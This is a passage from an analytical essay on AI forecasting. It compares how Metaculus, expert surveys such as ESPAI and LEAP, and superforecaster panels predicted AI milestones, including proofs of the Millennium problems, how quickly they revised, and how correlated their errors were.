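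Metaculus' question is much harder to satisfy, because the AI has to operate independently. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different groups of agents different versions of each one. When the agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The staff didn't have to supply any step of the proof, but they did more than start the agents. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper itself acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

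There is also a dispute about what the model had learned beforehand. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. But the company concedes that it may have trained its models partly on records of the pair's activity, stripped of identifying details, and a strict judge could count even that indirect contribution as human help.

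The case that AI produced the Riemann proof "independently" is weaker. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over months. Alpöge said that he set the direction and Claude proposed the key chain of steps, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). OpenAI's October results come closer to being independent, since most needed only a single prompt, but neither of the two Millennium problems was among them.

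The other obstacle is that Metaculus requires publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Alpöge didn't release a paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no journal could referee in the usual way. OpenAI did release a readable proof, but it has one less reason to submit it to a journal because it doesn't intend to claim the Clay prize, which requires formal publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance.

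The same events could thus resolve LEAP's question in 2026 and leave Metaculus' open for years. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in 2028 and Metaculus accepts it as independent work, the June 2026 median of 2035 will have been about seven years too late. If Metaculus rejects the proof, that median could still turn out about right, even though the forecasters presumably didn't foresee what happened in September. A good score would then be weak evidence that they had understood AI's progress in mathematics.

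As Todd describes it, ESPAI's milestone includes neither extra condition. It may have been reached before September 2026. Earlier editions judged feasibility by what a leading lab could do with a year of work. By that standard, solving a Millennium problem was arguably feasible in 2025, within a year of a survey whose median answer was about 2054.

### Why was almost everybody late?

Most forecasters seem to have overestimated the gap between hard problems with known answers and unsolved problems. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, and attributes the miss to overestimating this gap and to not expecting AI to master FrontierMath so quickly. The LEAP experts who dismissed the olympiad result had made the same assumption about the gap.

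The assumption was reasonable, because a mathematician who can solve every exercise in a textbook may never prove an important new theorem. But AI may have needed fewer wholly new ideas than people expected. Roman Sauer, another mathematician who wrote for Proofs and Prompts, recognized a favorite technique from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative, but part of that creativity was using an existing method where nobody had thought to try it. A number theorist cited by Torres says the Riemann proof also draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people know so much of the field well, so AI may have had an advantage in breadth of knowledge that is overlooked when it is compared with human careers.

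Forecasters in any group would have made this mistake if they judged tasks by how hard they are for humans. The researchers ESPAI surveyed had already made it with easier work. In 2022 they forecast a date for publishable new theorems that turned out to be more than a decade too late.

OpenAI underestimated its own new model despite having inside knowledge of it. The company began its attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumors that others had solved two Millennium problems and seeing a large jump in the model's abilities. It tried all six, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The model solved one within days. People outside the company couldn't see the new model, so they had much less information.

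A few people did expect something like this. Todd mentions that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the prediction "pure fantasy". One correct prediction, picked out afterwards, doesn't show that Schmidt was a better forecaster than the panelists, because many public figures make bold predictions about AI and some will be right by chance.

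### Does it matter who was least late?

The 16-year gap between the LEAP and ESPAI medians exaggerates how much more accurate LEAP's experts were, because the two groups' forecasts imply similar chances of a solution by September 2026. If the LEAP experts' probability rose steadily from zero in August 2025 to 20% at the end of 2030, they would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by that date. A similar steady rise from December 2024 to the ESPAI median gives about 3% for ESPAI's experts. Todd's forecast also implies about 3%.

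These are crude estimates, particularly for ESPAI, because few people who expect an event in 30 years spread its probability evenly from the first day. On the straight-line figures, LEAP's experts gave the outcome a probability only about a third higher than ESPAI's researchers did. If ESPAI's researchers really gave 1%, the gap would be much larger. The XPT's experts gave the olympiad outcome almost four times the probability that its superforecasters did, although both groups also considered it unlikely.

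The difference between LEAP and ESPAI could still have mattered to someone making plans in 2025. A university that relied on either median would have expected AI to take at least another 12 years to solve a problem of this kind. The LEAP experts also gave a 20% chance that this would happen by 2030, which was a much more useful warning because it was high enough to justify some preparation.

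## How quickly did each source revise after capability news?

Forecasters who underestimate AI can limit the harm from their mistake by correcting it quickly. A published date changes faster when people can revise it more often and when they move it further each time.

Metaculus users can change the community prediction on any day. ESPAI had no edition between 2016 and 2022, so for two years its figures couldn't reflect GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in mid-2020. LEAP first repeated a question after nine months. XPT participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so the late dates they forecast don't show that they were slow to respond to it.

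Publication can add a long delay. Researchers answered the latest ESPAI in December 2024, but judging by the date in the file's URL, AI Impacts seems to have posted the full report only in September 2026, the month OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

### The dates from 2020 to 2026

The early Metaculus forecasts below come from Alexander and 80,000 Hours. Each date marks a 50% chance that the target will have been met by then, and the targets differ as described earlier.

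| When | AI news | Metaculus | Surveys and panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | — | — | ESPAI: HLMI 2061, FAOL 2138 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | GPT-3 | Weakly general AI: 2055, then 2033, then about 15 years later again | — |
| Apr–May 2022 | PaLM and Gato | Weakly general AI drops sharply | — |
| June–Aug 2022 | — | — | ESPAI: HLMI 2060, FAOL 2164 |
| Oct 2022 | — | Weakly general AI 2028, general AI 2040 | XPT: superforecasters 2060, experts 2046 |
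| Nov 2022–Mar 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Weakly general AI hardly changes | Samotsvety: about 2042, earlier than in 2022 |
| Oct 2023 | — | — | ESPAI: HLMI 2047, FAOL 2116 |
| Dec 2024–Feb 2025 | o3 | General AI: Apr 2030 (Feb) | — |
| Oct 2025 | — | Weakly general AI Oct 2027, general AI June 2033 | — |
| Mar–May 2026 | — | General AI: Sept 2032 (Mar) | LEAP, if the panel recognizes AGI before 2100: superforecasters 2047, experts 2050 |
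| July 2026 | — | Weakly general AI Sept 2027, general AI Nov 2030 | — |
| Sept–Nov 2026 | Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs | — | — |

At one point in 2020, the Metaculus forecast for general AI was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. Alexander reports that the forecasts on both Metaculus questions that year were between the late 2030s and early 2040s. Both accounts can be right if the forecast date moved earlier quickly after GPT-3.

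All the AGI dates in the table are from before the mathematics results of autumn 2026, so they don't show how anyone responded to those results. Between late 2024 and June 2026, Metaculus users moved their date for AI independently solving a Millennium problem from 2039 to 2035, which was the right direction but not nearly far enough if the September proof counts.

### Metaculus users moved before ChatGPT, and researchers after it

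The sharp drop on Metaculus in spring 2022 followed two research papers that few people outside the field noticed. In April, Google described PaLM, a language model much like GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. Its results suggested that models would keep improving predictably as companies spent more on training them. In May, DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

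Alexander quotes several Metaculus users on why they changed their forecasts. One wrote that Google could now turn money into better models almost automatically. Another had already expected this from GPT-3 but was now less uncertain. A third, among the site's top 100 forecasters, thought the papers should have changed little and that the community's earlier forecasts had been badly out of line with the field. After this drop, neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had much effect on the forecast date for weakly general AI.

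AI Impacts surveyed researchers between June and August 2022, just after both papers and two years after GPT-3. The researchers put HLMI in 2060, only one year earlier than the 2016 sample had. The long gap between surveys can't explain this small change, because the researchers answered in 2022 with access to much of the same evidence as Metaculus users.

AI Impacts described the wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six years had passed since then, so the forecast date moved only about two years earlier. The researchers' date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved later, from 2138 to 2164, as did the dates for 27 of the 32 milestones in Alexander's comparison. Across all 32, dates moved later by a median of three years.

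Alexander relates the three-year shift in forecast dates to Platt's law, a joke that AI is always about 30 years away. The dates would have moved six years later between the two surveys if people had always said AI was the same number of years away, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates, so the actual shift was halfway between.

The next survey, in October 2023, came after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but found that this made no notable difference to opinions. The mix of people within those venues might also have changed. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, but even a 30-percentage-point rise in their share would account for only about three of the 13 years.

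The form of the question doesn't explain the shift either. In 2023, even the half of the sample with the later forecast expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years for both halves combined in 2022. Most of the 13-year shift was therefore probably a real change of opinion, though respondents may have been reacting to the year's publicity and open letters about AI risk as well as to what the new models could do.

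Nearer dates shifted by much less than 13 years. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027, and the 32 specific milestones moved earlier by one year on average (21 moved earlier and 11 later). As a proportion of the remaining wait, though, the near and distant shifts were similar. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by 37%, while a milestone that moved from 2027 to 2026 went from five years away to three, a fall of 40%. Researchers may have been revising their estimates of the general pace of progress, which would move distant dates by more years than near ones.

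Not every forecast date moved earlier, although the title of AI Impacts' 2024 report describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". In 2023, researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. By Todd's account, the answer in December 2024 was about 2054. The change could come from a new sample or the method of combining answers, but it is hard to see it as a response to a year of progress in AI mathematics.

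### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about halfway through the AI Digest survey, so some respondents made their forecasts before its results were available and others afterward. Binksmith and colleagues report that the later forecasts were generally higher.

The difference was especially large on FrontierMath, where the median forecast went from roughly 11% before o3 to roughly 51% afterwards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the earlier median about 30% below the final result of 40.7%, and the later one about 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because a median 30% lower in relative terms would have been about 28%, and Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the earlier median.

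Epoch AI considers the 51% forecast a slight over-reaction, but the respondents who made it may have judged the next year's progress correctly and started from too high a number. They expected o3's score to roughly double from 24%, a figure OpenAI had measured itself. Epoch AI's own best measurement of o3 was 18.7%, and its measurements decided the final result. The same proportional increase from 18.7% gives about 40%, almost exactly the outcome.

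For the other benchmarks, the effect of o3 has to be inferred from the direction of the overall error:

| Benchmark | Best score respondents were given, before and after o3 | Median of all forecasts | Likely effect of forecasting higher after o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 0.7 points too low | Much more accurate |
| Cybench | 35% throughout | 20 points too low | More accurate |
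| OSWorld | 24.5% throughout | 12.6 points too low | More accurate |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 0.03 too low | Unclear |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 7 points too high | Less accurate |

o3's reported score on SWE-bench Verified was misleading too. Binksmith and colleagues later ruled that the 71.7% didn't count because the model had been allowed five attempts at each problem. The best valid score at the end of December was 62%, so anyone who started from o3's figure started almost ten points too high. Epoch AI found that some of the lower forecasts came from people still using the old 55%, which probably brought the overall median closer to the result.

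This was a natural experiment without random assignment. Different people answered in January than in early December, and some of the January group may have taken the survey because o3 had excited them. Later respondents were also reacting partly to the survey's updated reference scores. Still, a difference in who answered is unlikely to explain a jump from 11% to 51% on FrontierMath. The change on the other benchmarks may have been much smaller, and the difference in respondents could explain a good part of it.

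### LEAP asked the same people twice

LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040 avoids the problem of changing respondents. The question uses Nate Silver's scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panelists assigned a probability to each level, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's expected level.

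Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both times:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did. When asked which level was most likely, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" by 2026. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

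Individual forecasts moved more than these small averages suggest, in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. If those shares apply to the 264, about 40 people raised their forecasts that much and 29 lowered them. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five. This count ignores everyone who moved by less than a level, so it is a weaker test than comparing the averages, but it shows that nine months of news didn't persuade the panel as a whole.

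Many of the large changes may not have been responses to news. Few people have a settled view on whether AI's impact will be closer to that of electricity or agriculture, and someone who answers twice may give different numbers without having learned anything. Such changes mostly cancel out in a large group, but the whole panel has only about 60 superforecasters. Their changes cancel out less well, so the difference between the rise in their forecasts and the rise in the experts' is uncertain.

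### When does a run of revisions show under-reaction?

People who use all the evidence they have can't predict which way they will next change their minds, so their revisions should average zero. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance and expects to say 40% next month should say 40% now. If a group's revisions keep going the same way, its members have probably been giving new evidence too little weight.

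"Average" matters here, because the revisions needn't go up and down equally often. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will pass some test by 2030. There is a 10% chance of a breakthrough next year that would raise the forecast to 65%, and otherwise it will slip to 15%:

20% = (10% × 65%) + (90% × 15%)

This forecaster will usually revise downwards by a little and occasionally upwards by a lot, and is making no mistake.

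Median dates make it hard to test how quickly forecasters revise, because a sensible forecaster's date should move later as time passes without news. Suppose someone in 2020 is certain that AGI will arrive between 2021 and 2060, with each year equally likely. Their median date is the end of 2040. If ten years pass without AGI or any other relevant news, only 2031 to 2060 remain, and the median moves to the end of 2045. A date that stays the same therefore already reflects some news in favor of earlier AGI.

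The Metaculus date for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2040 in October 2022 and April 2030 in February 2025, although the passing of time alone should have pushed it later. A 40-year shift in about five years is strong evidence that users' first forecasts were poor, but weaker evidence that they under-reacted to news. Early users might have reasoned well from what they knew in 2020 and then seen five unusually surprising years. Nobody can check how often such a run of surprises would occur, because there is only one history.

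Between October 2022 and February 2025, the date moved about ten years earlier. That pattern has since disappeared. The date moved about three years later by October 2025, then almost returned to its February 2025 value by July 2026. Had the earlier trend continued, the date would have been about 2027 by October 2025, but it was June 2033.

ESPAI's dates didn't move steadily in one direction either. The HLMI date moved earlier twice, while the FAOL date moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. Most of the specific milestones also moved later before 2022 and earlier afterwards. The 2022 answers look weakest, because researchers gave mostly later dates after six years of rapid progress. But the 2016 and 2022 samples were mostly different people, so the later dates don't show that many individuals changed their minds.

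*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the movement towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because it appears across surveys, markets and models. 80,000 Hours likewise found that every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates. But a test for under-reaction shouldn't count these movements separately. If five unrelated forecasts each had an even chance of moving either way, all five would move in the same direction one time in 16. If all five were responding to the success of language models, they would move together almost every time, and their agreement would be little stronger evidence than a single revision.

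LEAP's repeated question suits the test better than any AGI date because the same people forecast an expected level for a fixed year, which shouldn't drift as time passes. But one revision isn't enough to tell whether they under-reacted in 2025 or responded sensibly to surprising news since then. If superforecasters raise their average by a similar amount each time the institute repeats the question, under-reaction will become the more likely explanation.

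An individual forecast can also be too low without being an under-reaction. For example, in early 2025 Todd forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the faster new one. This was reasonable if both trends were equally likely to continue, even though it would be wrong whichever one did. Todd had moved to the faster trend by the end of 2025, and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

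### Did it pay to revise quickly?

In summer 2022, Metaculus users already expected weakly general AI in the late 2020s, but ESPAI did not show researchers revising their forecasts until more than a year later. The 2022 survey's poor record on the milestones that ChatGPT reached also suggests that researchers were slower to account for progress. Metaculus users hardly had to change their date after ChatGPT because they had already taken the underlying trend into account.

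The episode after GPT-3 is harder to judge. Alexander thinks Metaculus users overreacted when they cut more than 20 years from their date, and sees almost no reason for the 15 years they then added back. But if the July 2026 forecast of 2027 is about right, their first revision, to 2033, was only six years too late, while their next, to about 2048, was roughly 21 years too late. On that view, they responded well to GPT-3 and then lost confidence in a good forecast. This judges them against a later forecast because weakly general AI hasn't arrived under the question's rules, so the conclusion would change if 2027 turned out to be badly wrong.

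The changes in the general AI forecast since early 2025 look more like noise. Users moved their date from April 2030 to June 2033 while AI was beating most of the LEAP panelists' forecasts, then moved it back to November 2030 by July 2026. Someone making a ten-year plan would have done just as well checking the site once in February 2025 as following it for the next 17 months. Constant updating was more useful for questions with a close deadline, such as the 2025 benchmark scores.

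ESPAI's HLMI date moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, but that stability doesn't necessarily reflect careful thought, because the answers behind it were inconsistent and often missed what AI could already do. Forecasts based on an explicit model can still shift after capability news. Ajeya Cotra's calculation gave a median of 2052 for transformative AI in 2020, and two years later Cotra had moved to 2040. Part of that change was a response to language models that were more impressive than expected, but some came from a lower threshold for what counted as transformative and from corrected inputs, such as the price of computing.

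The AI Futures Project made the fastest large revision of 2026. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest forecast, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues had all moved to 2027. Their biggest reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

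Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November, so a big revision was appropriate if the estimate was right. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and the same calculation with 1.3 instead of 2 gives only about 1.2.

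Their result also depended on how much history they included. When they kept only the model's scenarios that matched the 1.7 figure for November, the median date was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution then appeared to be growing more slowly.

Others revised their views in the same weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists examples, including many skeptics and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. So many of these people were responding to one METR report that a lower estimate from METR would give most of them reason to move their dates later.

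## How independent are the sources of one another?

Two sources that agree don't necessarily provide twice as much evidence as one. AI Digest's respondents and early Metaculus forecasters gave almost the same figure for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025, but it was about half the actual total. Their agreement didn't show that they were right, because both groups had read much the same question and probably started from the same outdated revenue figure.

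A platform, a survey and a panel can make the same mistake because they share members or rely on the same information, or because something happens that nobody expected.

### What correlated errors do to an average

Averaging forecasts helps because people's errors partly cancel out. As Murphy and colleagues note, the usual argument for the wisdom of crowds assumes independent and unbiased judgments. If *n* forecasts have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between those errors is *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

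*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Each forecast's error has a part that all the forecasts share and a part of its own. The correlation *r* between the errors is the fraction of their variance that comes from the shared part. Averaging *n* forecasts divides the variance of the individual parts by *n* but leaves the shared part unchanged. With three sources and a correlation of 0.6, the average has 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 0.73, of the error variance of a single forecast. The three sources are therefore worth 1/0.73, or about 1.4, independent ones.

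Suppose that each forecast of a date typically misses by 10 years. The correlations in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

| Number of forecasts | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent forecasts | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 8.6 years |
| 300 | 0 | 300 | 0.6 years |
| 300 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 years |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 years |

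With a correlation of 0.3 between forecasters' errors, even an unlimited number of forecasters can't be worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent ones. ESPAI's thousands of respondents therefore don't automatically make it more reliable than a panel of a few hundred. Adding a second panel helps only if its members' shared errors differ from those of the first. Three panels of 300 would be worth about ten independent forecasters if the panels' shared errors were unrelated, but only about 3.3 if all 900 people shared the same error.

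The independence of two sources depends on how correlated their errors are, rather than how similar their answers are. Metaculus users and LEAP's experts give AGI dates about 20 years apart, but their errors could still be closely correlated if the same unexpected breakthrough would make both dates too late. Two forecasters can also agree because they are both right, in which case neither has made an error.

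Independence is not worth pursuing for its own sake. Three people who never read about AI might make unrelated errors, but their errors would also be larger. If each typically missed by 15 years, their average would miss by about 8.7 years, no better than the average of the three well-informed forecasters in the table whose errors have a correlation of 0.6.

### Who appears in more than one source?

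The XPT and LEAP have the closest ties. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both, and four of the five people who wrote the XPT's journal paper also helped write the LEAP paper. Both panels included superforecasters, most of whom had proved themselves in the same series of geopolitical tournaments. LEAP invited 67 superforecasters and about 60 took part, while 89 took part in the XPT. There seems to be no published count of how many served on both panels, but the overlap could be large.

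LEAP also shares part of its recruitment pool with ESPAI, since both invite authors from leading AI conferences. Of LEAP's 76 computer scientists, 23 had recently written top-rated papers at two of these conferences. But even if all 76 had answered ESPAI in 2023, they would have made up less than 3% of its respondents, so people taking part in both can't explain much of any agreement between the two.

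Nobody seems to have counted how many superforecasters, LEAP panelists or Samotsvety members also use Metaculus, where people can forecast under pseudonyms. LEAP's 60 superforecasters would be only about 3% of the 1,800 people who have forecast on weakly general AI there. But the newest 60 or so forecasts carry half the weight in the combined forecast, so a few dozen people who update often could have a large effect. Samotsvety isn't a separate population, since its members made their reputation partly in public forecasting contests.

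Some people and organizations have several roles:

| Person or organization | Roles |
|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | Helps lead Samotsvety; forecast the benchmarks in Hypermind's contest; helped run AI Digest's survey and write *AI 2027* |
| Benjamin Todd | Answers LEAP's surveys; wrote the 80,000 Hours review of AGI forecasts; graded several groups' forecasts in October 2026 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Built the model that Hadshar combined with XPT forecasts; came third in AI Digest's survey; gave feedback on a 2026 review of AGI forecasting by the research organization RAND |
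| Epoch AI | Has staff on LEAP's panel; runs the FrontierMath benchmark that LEAP and AI Digest ask about; helped analyze AI Digest's survey |
| Open Philanthropy | Helped fund LEAP; funded the adversarial collaboration on AI risk; commissioned AI questions from Metaculus |

One person's answer hardly changes the median of several hundred answers. These people and organizations have more influence through the questions they choose, the data they publish and the arguments that other forecasters read. For example, a reader who consults LEAP, the 80,000 Hours review and Todd's scorecard is reading the same person's work in all three.

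### Starting from the same figures

LEAP gives all its panelists the same background information with each question. This makes them better informed, but it can also give hundreds of people the same wrong starting point.

That seems to have happened with AI's use at work. Murphy and colleagues showed panelists an estimate that generative AI was assisting with 2% of US work hours. A newer version of the same study put the figure for November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. According to Todd, most panelists expected about 4% by the end of 2025, double the figure they saw, and the result was 5.7%. If the revised midpoint is right, use grew by only about 40%, so they overestimated the growth even though their forecasts were too low.

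Being given the same figures may also explain some of the agreement between groups. The Forecasting Research Institute told LEAP's panelists the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, and experts, superforecasters and the public all expected that length to roughly double by the end of 2026. But their median dates for it to reach eight hours ranged from 2028 for superforecasters to 2037 for the public. The groups evidently had different views about the pace of progress, which affected their forecasts less when the answer was close to the figure supplied.

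The background material sometimes includes other people's forecasts. For a question about AI's share of US electricity use, panelists read Epoch AI's estimate that the share could reach about 10% by 2030, along with official projections for all data centers. The median expert forecast was 7%. No group answered without this information, so it is unclear how much it influenced the forecasts.

LEAP takes some of its topics from forecasting platforms and earlier studies, so a question's framing can also spread from one source to another. Its panelists can compare their answers with everyone else's once the results come out, which may make later waves less independent than the first.

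Information also spreads without any organizer's help. Metaculus users usually see the community prediction before they answer. XPT participants discussed Metaculus in their written arguments, though they criticized it as too optimistic. ESPAI's respondents have less opportunity to copy a number, but they read many of the same papers and company announcements. A LEAP question, a Manifold market and the AI Futures Project's forecasts all use METR's measurements of task length, so an error in them could affect all three.

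Company statements and company spending aren't separate evidence either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND review that Cotra commented on, points out that the firms investing most in AI often predict the earliest AGI. Their predictions help justify the spending, which then makes the predictions look more credible.

AI models may become another shared influence on forecasters. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the first draft of that review, and its human authors directed, checked and revised it. Nobody seems to have counted how many forecasters use AI models for research. If many of them ask the same model for a base rate or a summary of the evidence, they could all repeat its mistakes without seeing one another's forecasts.

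Outside forecasters also share gaps in their information. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they do, Metaculus users, academics and most superforecasters will all underestimate the best systems for the same reason, even if they make their forecasts independently.

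### Who is missing from each source?

Two sources with no members in common can still share a bias if they attract the same kind of person. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and the researchers invited to ESPAI choose whether to respond, so both sources may attract people who are especially interested in AI's future. Grace compares ESPAI's 15% response rate with the 4% rate of another survey of AI researchers, which had 53% more respondents. The larger sample doesn't make up for the lower response rate, because adding respondents doesn't reduce bias if they are unusual in the same way as the rest.

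In 2023, 57.8% of ESPAI's respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as those without it, the true share among everyone invited would be about 41%. Non-response would then have caused a large error, but the survey's broad finding that many researchers are concerned would still hold. A bias that large also seems unlikely, since the survey's title mentions progress in AI and not risk.

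Non-response may also have affected the forecast dates. According to Murphy and colleagues, researchers who answered the 2016 ESPAI had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't, and such researchers tended to be more optimistic about when HLMI would arrive.

For LEAP, they compared the people they invited with those who answered the first survey:

| Characteristic | Invited | Responded | Responded, after weighting |
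|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |

The definition of ties to effective altruism was broad, covering anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or whose employer has received funding from the movement. People with such ties and lab employees may both expect AI to advance faster than other experts do. If so, having too many of one group and too few of the other could have roughly cancelled out, which may be one reason weighting barely changed the results.

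But weighting only gives more influence to the lab employees who responded, and they may differ from those who didn't. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies were. LEAP found only small differences between its industry experts and the others, but just 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Invited participants also recommended 172 other people. If they mostly suggested people they knew, this would have made the panel's members more alike in ways that the weighting can't correct.

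Crowd platforms, expert surveys and superforecaster panels may all have too many people who consider AI important, and comparing the three wouldn't reveal it. Outcomes provide a check on short-range questions, where forecasters mostly expected too little progress.

Estimates of extinction risk have no such check. The very high answers from the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggest that selection can change these estimates a great deal. Selection on Metaculus and LEAP is surely weaker, but nobody knows by how much.

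### Copying or a common surprise?

Recent forecasts suggest that the sources' errors are strongly correlated. Superforecasters and experts in the XPT both underestimated AI on all four questions about its abilities, and were on the same side of the result on both climate questions. If each group had been equally likely to guess too high or too low, independently of the other, they would have had a 1 in 64 chance of being on the same side all six times. ESPAI's 2022 respondents and LEAP's panelists also mostly expected too little progress.

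None of this proves that forecasters copied one another, because people who rely on the same public information can make the same error. Suppose two people separately study everything publicly known about AI in mathematics in 2025 and conclude that AI is probably a decade or more from solving a Millennium problem. If an unreleased model then solves one in 2026, both are wrong by about the same amount, although neither has seen the other's forecast. The XPT's four AI questions also all depended on language models, so they were not independent of one another, and the figure of 1 in 64 overstates the evidence.

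Some evidence points against widespread copying. LEAP's experts disagreed widely about the Millennium problems, and AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on some questions and underestimated it on others. But forecasters who disagree widely can still share a large error, since their dates for an event could differ by ten years and still be twenty years too late on average.

With enough resolved questions, researchers could estimate the correlation within a panel by comparing how far its average typically falls from the result with how far its members typically fall from that average. If the two distances were equal in a large panel, the correlation would be about 0.5, and even thousands of members would be only as informative as two independent forecasters. Estimating the correlation between a platform, a survey and a panel is harder, because all three would have to answer the same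 questions at about the same time.

Whether a correlation comes from copying or from surprise makes no difference to someone relying on an average, because the formula gives the same answer. The cause matters more when deciding how to improve the forecasts. Hiding the community prediction for longer, or giving background figures to only a random half of a panel, would reduce copying and show how much of it there had been. Neither would help forecasters anticipate a breakthrough that nobody outside one company could have known about. Better access to what AI companies know might help, but it would make each forecast more accurate without necessarily making the forecasts more independent.

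When a platform, a survey and a panel agree about near-term AI progress, they probably count as closer to one independent source than to three, because they rely on much the same public evidence and have often been wrong in the same direction. It is harder to judge how independent their forecasts of catastrophe are. The XPT's experts and superforecasters argued for months and still gave very different estimates, so they clearly weren't copying each other, but both groups' estimates could be far too high or far too low.

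## Does accuracy on short-range questions show whom to trust on long-range ones?

Many readers assume that people who forecast the next year well will also be better at forecasting 2050 or 2100. The case for trusting superforecasters on extinction rests largely on this assumption, because they earned the title mostly on questions that ran for two years or less. The same assumption underlies trusting AI experts because of their better record of forecasting benchmark results.

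There is little historical evidence on whether people who forecast accurately at short range also do so at long range. In a 2019 review quoted by the blogger niplav, Luke Muehlhauser found that old long-range forecasts rarely stated a degree of confidence, and that in most cases nobody could compare them with a simple baseline to judge how hard they had been.

### The XPT's direct test

After 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quartiles by their accuracy on those questions and compared the quartiles' estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate participants did not give clearly higher or lower estimates than the rest. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

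The test could have detected a strong relationship but could have missed a modest one. With 169 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 to count as significant, and the true correlation has to be at least about 0.21 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A correlation of 0.2 can matter a good deal in practice. If the standard deviation of people's risk estimates is a factor of ten, which is plausible for extinction, the typical estimate in the most accurate quartile would differ from that in the least accurate by a factor of about three.

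Luck makes small relationships even harder to detect. If half of the variation in accuracy scores came from chance, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only 0.21 (0.3 × √0.5). Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and good forecasters score only slightly better than mediocre ones on such questions.

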